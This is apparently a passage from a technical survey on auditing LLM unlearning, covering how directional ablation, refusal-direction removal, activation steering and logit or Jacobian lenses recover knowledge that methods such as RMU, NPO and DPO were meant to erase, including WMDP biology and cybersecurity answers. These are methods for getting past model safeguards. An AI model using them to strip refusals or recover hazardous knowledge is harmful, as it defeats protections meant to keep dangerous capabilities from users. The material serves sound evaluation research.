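Token position also matters. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate vector at each layer for each formatting token after the request. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on held-out prompts with little other effect on the model. Because they selected it by its effect on refusals, the selection could not leak anything about an answer key.

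### Why RMU leaves a removable direction

RMU trains a model on a loss with two terms, which Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write as

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x_F}\lVert h(x_F)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\lVert h(x_R)-h_0(x_R)\rVert^2.$$

$x_F$ is text from the forget set and $x_R$ is text from the retain set. The hidden state at one chosen layer is $h$ in the model being trained and $h_0$ in the original model. The unit vector $u$ is random and stays fixed throughout training. The constant $c$ sets the length of the target vector $cu$ (6.5 in the experiments), and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term (1,200). The first term pulls the hidden states for forget-set text towards the single point $cu$. The second term keeps the hidden states for retain-set text close to those of the original model.

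In the Zephyr-7B version that Łucki and colleagues tested, this training changed only layers 5, 6 and 7 of 32, counting from zero. The other 29 layers are identical to the original model's, so any fact they store is still there, but the layers after 7 now receive different input.

Łucki and colleagues examined this model's hidden states at layer 7, token by token, as it processed one biology question. Before the first specialised term, the states differed from one another, as they do in the original model. From that term onwards, nearly all of them pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.8 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). Harmless questions can trigger the disruption too. When asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the model gave sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer" as "sananitizer" and ended in repeated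 fragments.

RMU pushes every forgotten prompt towards the same point, so the push survives averaging and a difference of means can find it.

Changing the target during training does not get around this, because it prevents most of the unlearning. *Beyond Forgetting* tested the change on a close relative of RMU that adds the random vector to the original hidden state. With a fixed vector, Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new vector at each training step, it fell only to 53.1%, and the hidden states hardly moved (their cosine similarity to the original ones was 0.98, against 0.11 with the fixed vector), because the pushes in different directions cancelled out. The method therefore depends on the fixed target that also makes it easy to reverse.

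Dang and colleagues found that RMU works in early layers, from about 3 to 10, and fails in later ones, where the hidden states are already longer than $c$. Their *Adaptive RMU* scales the target to the length of each text's original hidden state, which makes unlearning effective at most layers. But it still uses a fixed $u$, so ablation should work against it too.

Their theoretical analysis assumes that a well-unlearned model turns every hidden state for forgotten text into $cu$ plus a small random error. If that were true, removing $u$ would leave only the error, and the model could no longer tell questions apart. But ablation restores correct answers, so the remainder must still contain information about the question. The remainder can be small, because each layer rescales its input before using it.

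### What each kind of direction brings in

Arditi and colleagues computed their *refusal direction* from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, without any answers. Such a direction contains almost no information about a forgotten fact. Removing it can help recover the fact only if refusal is blocking the answer, and ordinary RMU doesn't block answers that way. In *Beyond Forgetting*, unlearning with a random target vector barely changed Zephyr-7B's refusal rate on harmless instructions, which went from 8.6% to 9.6%.

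A refusal direction would be a poor choice there because removing it would leave nearly all of RMU's noise in place. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector drawn evenly from all directions has less than one chance in a hundred million of having a cosine above 0.1 with any given direction. When *Beyond Forgetting* used a refusal vector as the target instead, Llama-3-8B refused every harmless instruction in the test, up from 3.8%. The refusal direction would be the obvious one to remove from such a model. A tester who doesn't know how a model was unlearned should try both kinds of direction.

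A more direct approach is to run the same prompts through the original and unlearned models and take the difference between their hidden states. This cancels the subject of the prompts and leaves the change that unlearning made. Łucki and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that a GPT-4 model had written from papers in the forget set. The drawback is that half of the hidden states come from the original model, which still has the answers.

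The remaining way to find the direction needs only the unlearned model. Łucki and colleagues compared its hidden states on forget-topic questions with its hidden states on either WikiText passages or MMLU questions. The forget-topic questions differ from the other prompts in subject as well as in whether they trigger the suppression, so the resulting direction reflects both differences.

### What ablation recovered in 2024

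An early experiment on RMU compared the original and unlearned models and removed one direction throughout the network. Łucki and colleagues report that this raised accuracy on WMDP biology to 54.2%, closing about 71% of the gap between the unlearned and original models. It closed about 45% of the gap on cybersecurity. These results made it reasonable to suspect that RMU had removed the remaining knowledge more deeply.

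Łucki and colleagues then used a separate direction for each layer, which closed the rest of the gap between the unlearned model's score on the biology questions and the original model's 64.4%.

| Model | Biology, no attack | Biology, best layer read directly | Biology, after ablation | Share of the gap recovered by ablation | MMLU before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% | 64.7% | 101% | 57.1%, 57.3% |
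| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% | 45.1% | 45% | 52.1%, 45.6% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 48.2% | 50.7% | 62% | 49.7%, 46.7% |

On cybersecurity, ablating one direction per layer raised the RMU model's score from 27.7% to 41.6%, compared with 42.6% for the original model. This closed 93% of the gap, about twice the share that ablating a single direction had closed. Most of the knowledge that the single direction had failed to recover was still in the model.

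Removing the direction at layer 7 alone gave 56.7% on biology, close to the 54.2% of the single-direction experiment, while removing the directions at layers 5, 6 and 7 recovered all of the lost accuracy. The disruption apparently starts before layer 7, in directions that differ somewhat from layer to layer, so removing a single direction there can't repair all of it.

The table's third column comes from the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers. It gives 66.2% at the best layer of the original model and 48.2% for the DPO model, nearly as much as ablation recovers (the paper's text gives this figure as 56%). The DPO model, which was trained to refuse, evidently computes many of the answers but does not output them.

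In the RMU model, by contrast, hardly any answers are readable at any layer, yet ablation restores all of the lost accuracy. The later layers receive noise, so they don't retrieve the facts they would otherwise supply. Łucki and colleagues describe unlearning as removing knowledge from the residual stream more effectively than refusal training does. This is true of the residual stream, but the weights still hold the knowledge.

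NPO was the most resistant to ablation, but this only weakly supports Łucki and colleagues' view that it shows signs of deeper unlearning. The NPO loss acts on the probabilities of answers and sets no target for the hidden states, so there is little reason to expect a single direction at each layer to account for its effect. Removing the direction at any one layer raised the NPO and DPO scores to 38% at most, at layer 15, so the suppression seems to be spread across many layers. Ablation also lowered the NPO model's MMLU score by 6.5 points, and the same damage may have destroyed some of the biology answers it was meant to release. Fine-tuning on a thousand general biology samples restored NPO's full score, which suggests that much of the knowledge ablation failed to recover was still in the weights.

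This damage can be mistaken for excellent unlearning, as the NPO model for cybersecurity shows. Ablation at every layer lowered its cybersecurity score from 32.7% to 23.4%, but it also broke the model, lowering its MMLU score from 55.2% to 25.6%, which is about chance. Removing a direction only at layer 15 gave 35.0% on cybersecurity and left MMLU at 55.4%.

The result can also depend on the prompt format. Łucki and colleagues tried replacing the difference of means with the first principal component, the line along which a collection of hidden states varies most. Ablating it raised the RMU model's score to 53.7% when the questions were in the model's chat format but only to 34.1% when they were in plain text, so a tester who used only plain text would have reported a near failure.

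### Does the original model supply some of the answers?

All the main results rely on hidden states from the original model, so some of the recovered knowledge might have come from that model. Łucki and colleagues compared different sources for the directions, which is relevant to this possibility.

| Source of the directions | RMU, biology | NPO, biology | DPO, biology | RMU, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
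| No ablation | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% | 57.1% |
| Unlearned model only, forget topic against WikiText | 52.5% | 49.4% | 47.8% | 52.4% |
| Unlearned model only, forget topic against MMLU | 54.6% | 42.2% | 56.1% | 53.7% |
| Original against unlearned model | 64.9% | 45.7% | 56.1% | 56.8% |

The last row differs slightly from the main results, and by more than five points for DPO, so small differences between rows mean little. The gap for RMU is larger, with directions from the unlearned model alone reaching at most 54.6%, 10.3 points below those that use the original model.

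The 54.6% accuracy is strong evidence of hidden retention, whatever explains the gap between it and 64.9%. By the formula given earlier, scoring 54.6% requires about 365 bits of information about the answers, and no model that had this information was used to compute the directions. The score is also 8.6 points above the 46% that comes from always choosing the longest option. The dispute is over the roughly 280 additional bits needed to reach 64.9%.

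One explanation is that the original model gives a better estimate of the direction. Write $s$ for the signal that RMU adds and $t$ for the ordinary difference between biology questions and the comparison text. Running identical prompts through both models isolates $s$. Using the unlearned model alone gives $s+t$. If $s$ and $t$ are at right angles, then removing the direction of $s+t$ leaves this fraction of the signal in place:

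$$\frac{\lVert t\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert s\rVert^2+\lVert t\rVert^2}}.$$

When $t$ is half as long as $s$, the fraction is about 45%. The ablation also deletes some of what distinguishes biology from other subjects, which the model needs. This explanation fits the MMLU column, where ablating the unlearned-only directions lowered the score by 3.4 to 4.7 points and ablating the original model's directions lowered it by 0.3. It would also explain why MMLU questions made a slightly better comparison than WikiText for RMU. They share the biology questions' multiple-choice format, so $t$ should be smaller.

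The other explanation is that the directions contain some of the answers, which came from the original model's hidden states. Those states reflect what the original model knows about the prompts, and averaging may not remove all of that information. An average over thousands of biology questions could keep whatever their answers have in common.

The rest of the table counts against this. The last row used the same original model for all three methods, so if answers had been leaking from that model, using it should have helped with all three. But it did no better than the MMLU comparison for DPO, and worse than the WikiText comparison for NPO. Ablation is also poorly suited to transmitting facts, because it only deletes. Deleting the same directions would have to remove just the right thing on hundreds of different questions.

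Łucki and colleagues also recovered answers without removing anything from the hidden states. They used the layer-7 direction only to find tokens whose hidden states pointed strongly along it. They broke up those words with a space or a symbol such as a tilde, and repeated this until they had dealt with the strongly aligned tokens. The RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original on the altered questions, whereas inserting symbols at fixed intervals had done little. The altered questions also improved the accuracy of an RMU version of another model, Mixtral, by up to 29%. Misplaced spaces and tildes seem unlikely to have taught either model biology, so the better estimate is the more likely explanation, though these results don't prove it.

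A direct test would estimate the direction on one topic and measure recovery on another. The two topics have to share a target vector $u$. The released Zephyr-7B model has different random vectors for biology and cybersecurity, so a direction estimated on biology could fail on cybersecurity simply because the target vectors differ.

TOFU's invented authors would suit this test better. The tester could use RMU with a single $u$ to unlearn 20 authors, estimate directions from questions about ten of them, and ask about the other ten. The original model's hidden states for the first ten contain very little information about the lives of the other ten. If directions from the original model still outperform directions from the unlearned model on the other ten, the advantage comes from a better estimate. If they do better only on the first ten, they probably carried information about those authors.

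TOFU also has a retain-only model, which could replace the original model in the calculation. It can process the same questions, so their subject still cancels out, but it was never trained on the answers. If the answers were recovered as well as with the original model, that would show that the calculation doesn't need the original's knowledge of these authors.

A tester who carries out the unlearning can go further and ablate $u$ itself. RMU draws $u$ at random before training, so $u$ contains no information about any answer. The tester can make a rough attempt without a record of $u$. Dang and colleagues note that RMU draws each element of $u$ from between 0 and 1, so they are all positive. In thousands of dimensions, such a vector has a cosine of about 0.87 with the direction whose elements are all equal. Removing that direction would halve the length of the added vector, without prompts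 or a second model. This might not be enough to bring the answers back, but if it did, there would be little reason to think the tester had supplied them.

### Checking that a refusal direction controls refusal

When a tester removes a refusal direction and the forgotten answers don't return, the knowledge may be gone, or the direction may never have controlled refusal in that model.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found large differences between model families. Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' method, then edited the weights so that they could not write along it.

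| Model | Refusal rate before the edit | Refusal rate after the edit | Accuracy of a probe for moral content, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% | 100%, 100% |

The same edit removed all refusals from two models but only about half from the third, the Llama model. The linear probe did not detect this difference because it predicted whether a text had moral content, and that information stayed readable in all three models. A tester therefore has to count refusals to know whether the edit worked. If someone had trained the Llama model to refuse questions about a forgotten subject, and those refusals responded to the edit in the same way, about half would remain, and a tester could easily mistake them for missing knowledge.

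In a fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, no single direction worked. The best direction that kept the text coherent reversed 4% of refusals. Another removed 88% of them, but only by turning the output into nonsense.

The way a tester removes the direction matters too, so success with one implementation does not show that another will work. On OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson also subtracted the refusal direction from the hidden states at layer 16 alone, and the refusal rate rose from 62% to 78%. Of 100 harmful requests, 33 switched from compliance to refusal and 17 switched the other way. Removing five random directions at the same layer changed none of the decisions, so the refusal direction did affect them, but removing it did not consistently prevent refusal. The choice of layer may partly explain this result, since the successful weight edit had used layer 19.

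A refusal direction may also represent more than refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could represent a concept such as "harm" or "danger". In Reblitz-Richardson's Llama model, removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60.4%, while removing random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. If a direction helps a model understand dangerous subjects, removing it could destroy the answers that the tester hopes to recover.

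The check therefore has to use the unlearned model itself and the same method of removal as the main test. Removing the direction should sharply reduce refusals of held-out harmful requests while the text stays coherent, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. Removing or adding random directions of the same length should do neither. The model's MMLU score should stay close to its earlier value. If the direction fails this check, a failure to recover the forgotten answers is no evidence either way about whether the model still has them. The conclusion drawn from a successful recovery depends much less on what the direction represents.

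## Adding a steering vector that points to the forgotten subject

Steering works by addition. The tester picks a vector $v$ and a strength $c$, and while the model runs, replaces a hidden state $h$ with

$$h'=h+c\,v.$$

Ablation only removes what a hidden state already contains along some direction, whereas steering adds the same vector whether or not the model had computed anything like it. Steering can therefore introduce the answer itself, so a tester who recovers a fact this way has to check whether the vector supplied it.

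In *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024) tried to build a vector that points to the forgotten subject, using only the unlearned model and questions about that subject.

### Subtracting the same question about someone else

To test the unlearned Harry Potter model on the question "Who is Harry Potter's best male friend?", the tester writes several versions with the name replaced, such as "Who is Jack Turner's best male friend?" Seyitoğlu and colleagues replaced simple names by hand and used GPT-4 for harder terms such as places and institutions, with 5 to 25 replacements for each. Every prompt ends with the start of an answer, such as "Harry Potter's best male friend is", so that the next token should begin the friend's name.

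At that point the tester records the hidden state at one chosen layer: $h$ for the original question and $h_1,\dots,h_N$ for its $N$ rewrites. The steering vector is the difference between the original and the average rewrite:

$$v=h-m,\qquad m=\frac{h_1+\dots+h_N}{N}.$$

All the prompts ask for a best male friend, so most of the activation due to that shared request should cancel, leaving whatever Harry Potter's name adds. The tester adds the scaled steering vector $c\,v$ while the model generates the first token of its answer, then lets the model continue without it.

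Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, the first being the score for "Ron" and the second the score for a bland name, "Tom". The unlearned model reaches $(2,3)$ on the original question, so it prefers "Tom". Two rewrites give $(0,4)$ and $(2,4)$, with mean $(1,4)$. The steering vector is $(1,-1)$, and with $c=2$ the steered state is

$$(2,3)+2\,(1,-1)=(4,1),$$

so the model now prefers "Ron".

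Here the tester adds the vector to the same hidden state that produced it, so the steered state is

$$h+c\,(h-m)=m+(1+c)(h-m).$$

With $c=2$, steering triples the difference between the question and its rewrites. In the example, "Ron" scored one point higher for Harry than for the strangers, and steering raised that to three points. If unlearning had removed the difference, steering would have nothing to amplify. If unlearning had made "Ron" score lower for Harry than for the strangers, steering would lower it further. In a real model, other layers follow the steered one, so this is only approximate, but it should be fairly accurate near the output.

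Seyitoğlu and colleagues also describe an averaged version, which adds the mean of $v$ over all the questions to each question. It can't supply "Ron" for one question and "Draco" for another, so it carries less information about individual answers. The averaged version also requires a collection of questions about the subject. They used the per-question vector for their main results because an attacker could apply it more easily.

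### It worked on Harry Potter and failed elsewhere

The Harry Potter test had 62 "who" and "what" questions that Llama 2 7B answers easily. Seyitoğlu and colleagues steered just before the last layer with $c=2$ and sampled 2,000 short answers to each question, with the randomness set high.

An attacker doesn't know which of the 2,000 answers is right, but can guess that it is the most common one. Each answer's score is therefore how often its most common word appears across the samples, ignoring words like "the". The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.75 for the unlearned model, 0.92 with steering and 0.98 for Llama 2.

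Steering therefore closed about three quarters of the gap in AUC, but it may not have recovered three quarters of the facts. The AUC is calculated over sampled answers, so a question with 1,500 correct samples weighs far more than one with ten. The model also did slightly worse on a few questions with steering. The share of questions whose most common answer is correct would be easier to interpret.

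The method failed on TOFU. Seyitoğlu and colleagues tested a small model, Phi-1.5, on 40 questions about two invented authors. For almost every question, the correct keyword appeared no more often with steering than without it, and sometimes less often.

Steering also failed on 20 facts overwritten with ROME, a method that edits the weights to replace one fact with a false one. For prompts such as "The mother tongue of Go Hyeon-jeong is", steering made the planted answer less likely and spread the probability over other words, but it did not restore the true answer. This result does not fit the arithmetic above well. The edited model gives the planted answer specifically for that name, so amplifying the difference should have made that answer more likely.

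### Many associations, or just the right vocabulary?

Seyitoğlu and colleagues attribute the difference to the breadth of the subject. A model learns about Harry and Ron from books, scripts, articles and blog posts, and can connect them through their school or adventures. Unlearning removes many of these connections, and steering towards the subject restores enough of them for the model to reach the answer. The model may have learned an invented author's birthplace from a single sentence in the training data, so steering towards the author doesn't help.

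But steering could also succeed on Harry Potter without restoring any particular fact. Steering towards the subject makes its vocabulary more likely, and the question narrows the choice. If the question asks for a school, "Hogwarts" is the obvious word. If it asks for a male friend, "Ron" is a good guess for a model that associates the name with the books but has no information about the friendship. The fictional authors in TOFU have no famous vocabulary, so this explanation also predicts that steering fails on TOFU.

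This is a serious possibility because of how the vector is built. The original question and its rewrites share the relation "best male friend", so subtraction removes much of that relation and keeps the name. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, found a similar effect when storing users' statements as steering vectors. One user said "I can't stand jazz music." When Jumle subtracted the hidden states for similar statements about rock, pop and other music, the vector kept "jazz" but lost the dislike. When later asked for music to cook to, the steered model recommended Miles Davis. Subtracting the hidden states for the opposite statement, "I'm a huge jazz fan", preserved the dislike.

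A tester can use pairs of questions with the same kind of answer to check whether steering restores facts or only vocabulary. If it restores facts, "Ron" should become more likely when the question is about Harry's best friend, and "Draco" when it is about his rival at school. If it restores only vocabulary, both names should become more likely on both questions. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) applies the same standard to small networks trained to report which features an input contains. In some of them, taking the absolute value of a suppressed score failed to repair detection because it gave wrong results on inputs without the feature, but restoring the network's saved bias, a constant added to the score, worked.

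The three experiments differed in their models and unlearning methods as well as in breadth. Llama 2 learned about Harry Potter in pretraining, while Phi-1.5 learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning. The Harry Potter procedure had trained the model to continue the books as if their special terms were generic ones. Subtracting renamed questions and amplifying what remains nearly reverses that training, which may be why it worked so well there. To test breadth more fairly, researchers could invent a long series of novels with many linked characters, teach it and TOFU's authors to the same model, and apply the same unlearning method to both.

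### Later work recovers the TOFU facts with another vector

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* gives good evidence that steering can reach narrow facts. It used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, fine-tuned on TOFU's authors, and unlearned two of those authors by training the models to prefer "I don't know" answers. Its steering vector points towards the change that unlearning makes, so the attack subtracts it.

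To build the vector, the experimenters unlearned a different group of authors from the fine-tuned model, giving an auxiliary unlearned model. They ran questions about those authors through both models and averaged the differences between the hidden states at each layer, then scaled each average to a unit vector $g$. They then went back to the model under test, asked about its own two forgotten authors, and replaced the hidden states in several neighbouring layers with

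$$h'=h-\alpha\lVert h\rVert\,g.$$

Adding the steering vector recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random vectors of the same length produced small gains, perhaps because a large enough disturbance weakens the suppression. The attack also worked on Gemma after unlearning with gradient ascent and NPO, where the best recovery scores in English were 56% and 69%, respectively.

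Both models used to compute the vector still knew the two tested authors, but the prompts never mentioned them, so the vector is very unlikely to contain their birthplaces or book titles. The experimenters deliberately tuned the strength and the number of layers on the tested questions to estimate the worst possible leak. Even a search over 300 settings would convey only about 8 bits, enough for one or two short answers but far too little for half the answers to 40 questions. This is much better evidence of hidden retention than the Harry Potter result, and it suggests that the earlier failure on TOFU came from the choice of vector. But the models were different, so it doesn't prove that Phi-1.5 had kept the facts.

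In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the renaming attack to three chat models and three subjects: Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. Of the five unlearning methods they tested, only gradient ascent kept the attack close to chance on all three models. They ran it without a term to protect other knowledge, which often wrecks a model, so this result may reflect damage more than erasure. Their AUC measures how well the frequency of correct words separates steered samples from unsteered ones, so it isn't comparable with 0.92. They add the vector on the first pass that processes a single token. In ordinary text-generation software that pass produces the second new token, so their version may steer one token too late.

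Peleg and colleagues also compared question-minus-rewrite vectors for Harry Potter with those for TOFU authors whom the models had never learned about. The average cosine similarity between vectors, over ten models, was 0.21 for Harry Potter and 0.08 for TOFU. They interpret the higher similarity for Harry Potter as a sign of knowledge. But the Harry Potter questions share one subject, while the TOFU questions were a random sample from a set covering 200 authors. Vectors for many different people should point in more varied directions whether or not the model knows them. A hundred questions about one unknown person would make a better comparison.

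*LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) introduces LUNAR, which moves the hidden states for forgotten questions towards a region where the model refuses to answer. Subtracting the vector used in unlearning did not bring the answers back. The paper suggests that training never quite reaches its target, so subtracting the intended shift doesn't return the hidden states to where they started. If so, the attack failed because it used the intended shift rather than the actual one, and the knowledge may still be there. A tester should instead measure the shift in the finished model, by comparing the hidden states for questions it refuses with those for questions it answers, and try subtracting it at several strengths.

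### What the tester puts into the vector

| What the tester supplies | Could it carry answers? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Names in the question | Yes, if a name hints at the answer | Ask the same questions without steering |
| The rewriter's choice of words to replace | A little, if the rewriter knows the subject and favours telling replacements | Fix a list of replacements before looking at the answers |
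| The start of the answer | It reveals the kind of word that comes next, and sometimes part of the answer | Use the same start without steering, and steer without the start |
| Layer and strength | A few bits | Choose them on questions outside the test |
| Hidden states from a model that knows the answers | Yes | Use the unlearned model alone, or prompts about other facts |
| Text that contains the answer | Yes, directly | Search every prompt for the answers |

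Names matter most in the ROME test, where some correct answers were already among the model's most likely words. Seyitoğlu and colleagues attribute this to the names, since a Korean name suggests that the person speaks Korean.

Giving the model the start of the answer can be enough to recover forgotten information without steering, as it was for the name of the author born in Kuwait City in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. The start of the answer also affects the vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that the most effective vectors come from hidden states where the model is about to produce the behaviour the tester wants. Recording the hidden state just before the answer should therefore make steering stronger, but also make the vector more likely to contain the answer's first word. As with ablation, that word is evidence of retention only if the vector comes from the unlearned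 model alone and the prompts don't reveal the word.

Jumle tests steering vectors made from text that does contain the answer, such as "My dog's name is Pepper." Across 12 such facts, the right word ranked among the vector's top ten vocabulary words only in roughly the last sixth of the network, which is where Seyitoğlu and colleagues steered. Steered models used the fact correctly in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96% to 98% when the statement was in the prompt. At higher steering strength, most replies were loops such as "I Pepper Pepper Pepper", which a test that only looks for the keyword would count as a success.

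Yes-or-no questions can help test whether steering has restored more than a word. Jumle asked "Is my dog called Pepper?" and "Is my dog called Max?" Steering never improved accuracy on such pairs, where one answer is yes and the other is no, while putting the fact in the prompt raised it from 50% to 94%. For Harry Potter, the tester could ask whether Harry's best friend is Ron, and whether it is Draco. Correct answers to both would suggest that steering had restored more than a word. Failure would be less informative, because a vector built to affect the first word of an answer may not help the model judge whether a statement is true.

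### Controls for a steering result

The tester should compare the steering vector with random vectors of the same length, adding them at the same layer and token and searching just as thoroughly for the best strength. This is a weak control, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions hardly ever favours one particular name. A steering vector that outperforms the random ones has a meaningful direction, but that direction could represent the subject, the answer or the suppression.

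Recovering an answer with a vector from another subject would be stronger evidence of retention than recovering it with the Harry Potter vector. The tester can subtract the activations for renamed questions from those for questions about Star Wars, then add the result to the activations for questions about Harry Potter. If the model then answers "Ron", the vector didn't work by pointing to Harry Potter, and it almost certainly didn't contain "Ron" either. Swapping vectors between two Harry Potter questions checks for the vocabulary effect. If the vector from a question about Harry's school is as effective at recovering "Ron" as the vector from the question about his best friend, the useful part of the vector was the subject.

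The most direct way to check what a vector supplies is to use a model that never learned the subject. Nobody has a Llama 2 trained without Harry Potter, but TOFU provides a retain-only model. Repeating the procedure inside that model, including the rewrites, shows how often the names and the start of the answer are enough to produce the answer. Copying the unlearned model's vector into the retain-only model shows whether the vector carries the answer. Both models come from the same starting model, so their hidden states should be similar, but the tester should first confirm that a vector for a fact both models know has the same effect in each. If the copied vector makes the retain-only model name the forgotten birthplace, the vector contained it, and the tester has to trace where it came from. If the vector works only in the unlearned model, the birthplace most likely came from that model's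 weights.

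## Reading hidden states without training anything

In ablation and steering, a tester changes a model's hidden states and then checks its output. A tester can instead let the unlearned model run normally and look for the forgotten answer in its hidden states. A hidden state is a list of numbers, so the tester needs a way to translate it into words. A classifier trained on the forgotten answers could do this, but it might learn those answers from its training examples. Methods that avoid this risk use the model's existing layers or a translation fitted to unrelated text.

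### Applying the output layer early

The simplest method is the *logit lens*, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. A model normally applies its output layer to the hidden state after the last layer. The logit lens applies it to the hidden state at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$z_{\ell,p}=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell,p}).$$

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, as if the remaining layers did nothing. In GPT-2, the middle layers often produced sensible guesses. For example, after "model with 175", one early guess was "million", where the real text had "billion".

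The logit lens works because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a direction that favours "Ron" at the last layer tends to favour it a few layers earlier too. This isn't guaranteed, because, as nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its hidden states at every layer and still compute the same output. The hidden states would contain the same information, but the logit lens would decode them into nonsense.

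*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the logit lens was applied to two open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word at more than half the layers was often just the token the model had read. The logit lens also favours some words whatever the text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, while the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. A forgotten name could therefore rank high or low for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

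Unlearning can make the problem worse by moving the hidden states. The logit lens recovered hardly any answers from Łucki and colleagues' RMU model, although ablation restored all the accuracy the model had lost on biology. The logit lens also misses facts stored along a direction $v$ that has no effect on the output probabilities, which is the case *Do LLMs Really Forget?* analyses. If $W_U v$ adds the same amount to every token's logit, moving the hidden state along $v$ doesn't change the probabilities in either the output or the lens.

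*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) overstates what its logit lens results show. After unlearning at middle layers, the lens recovered only 1.50% of the forgotten facts in English and 1.18% in Hindi, and the paper concludes that the knowledge is gone from the model's internal representations. The lens could have recovered just as little if the model still held the facts but represented them differently.

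The logit lens is even less informative if the model was trained against it during unlearning. *TULIP* (2026) introduces a method that pushes the hidden state at a chosen layer towards a right angle with the forgotten token's row of $W_U$. This drives the token's score at that layer towards zero, whether or not the fact is still encoded along other directions.

### Allowing for the layers that remain

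Belrose and colleagues' *tuned lens* improves the translation by accounting for what the later layers do. It translates each layer's hidden state using a learned matrix and constant, trained to reproduce the model's own final output. It never trains on correct answers, so it can't learn them that way. But unlearning has changed the final output, so a tuned lens that matched it perfectly would reproduce the suppression.

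Researchers at Anthropic introduced an alternative, the *Jacobian lens*, in 2026. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each number of one vector on each number of another. Here it relates the hidden state at layer $\ell$ to the hidden states after the last layer, $L$, at the same and later token positions. The lens averages this matrix over ordinary text:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{x,p,p'\ge p}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,p'}(x)}{\partial h_{\ell,p}(x)}\right],\qquad z_{\ell,p}=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_{\ell,p}).$$

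The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing.

A two-number example shows how the Jacobian lens can reveal a suppressed answer. Suppose the output layer scores "Ron" by the first number and "a" by the second, and the hidden state at a middle layer is $(1,3)$. The logit lens ranks "a" first. But if the later layers normally swap the two numbers, the Jacobian lens gives $(3,1)$ and ranks "Ron" first. Suppose that on questions about Harry Potter, the later layers then subtract 3 from the first number and add 2 to the second. The final state is $(0,3)$, so the model outputs "a". The Jacobian lens still ranks "Ron" first, because it was fitted on ordinary text, where the swap occurs but the suppression doesn't.

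Fitting the lens requires no labels. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used 300 passages from WikiText, each cut to 128 tokens. Fitting takes more computation than the logit lens does, because every passage requires one backward pass through the model for each number in the hidden state. Once the lens is fitted, each reading needs only one extra matrix multiplication.

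Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) also show, in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, that the averaging favours directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay much the same across contexts and token positions. An association specific to one invented author may not behave like that, so the lens could miss it. The improvement over the logit lens can also be small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that, between 61% and 94% of the way through Minerva-7B, the Jacobian lens found 25 suppressed answers and the logit lens found 21.

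### The J-Access audit

Song and colleagues built the J-Access audit on the Jacobian lens and applied it to TOFU models that had unlearned 20 authors. Each question pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name, and the target words were the full name and its parts. They excluded questions on which the model output the name, since ordinary tests would catch those. On the rest, they applied the lens at several token positions and across a band of middle and later layers, which they had chosen using other authors. A question counted as a hit if any target word ranked in the top ten at any of these positions and layers.

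A search that wide will produce some hits by luck. Song and colleagues therefore run the same questions through the retain-only model and the original model. If $A$ is the share of questions with a hit, the score is

$$\text{J-Access}=\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retain-only}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{retain-only}}}.$$

Suppose the lens finds the name on 60% of the questions in the original model, 10% in the retain-only model and 45% in the unlearned model. The score is $35/50=0.7$. A score of 0 means the name is no easier to find than in a model never trained on the author, and 1 means it is as easy to find as before unlearning.

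85% of the 398 models had more hits than the retain-only model. For 73%, the difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The median score was 0.69, but scores varied widely between methods.

| Method | What the training does | Above retain-only level | Significantly above | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | Teaches "I don't know" answers | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
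| RMU | Pushes hidden states towards a random vector | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
| UNDIAL | Imitates the original model's outputs with the forgotten tokens' logits lowered | 100% | 96% | 0.88 |
| AltPO | Favours alternative answers over the forgotten ones | 85% | 67% | 0.75 |
| Gradient difference | Raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | Applies a simpler NPO that doesn't refer to the original model | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
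| IdkDPO | Favours "I don't know" over the forgotten answers | 87% | 78% | 0.59 |
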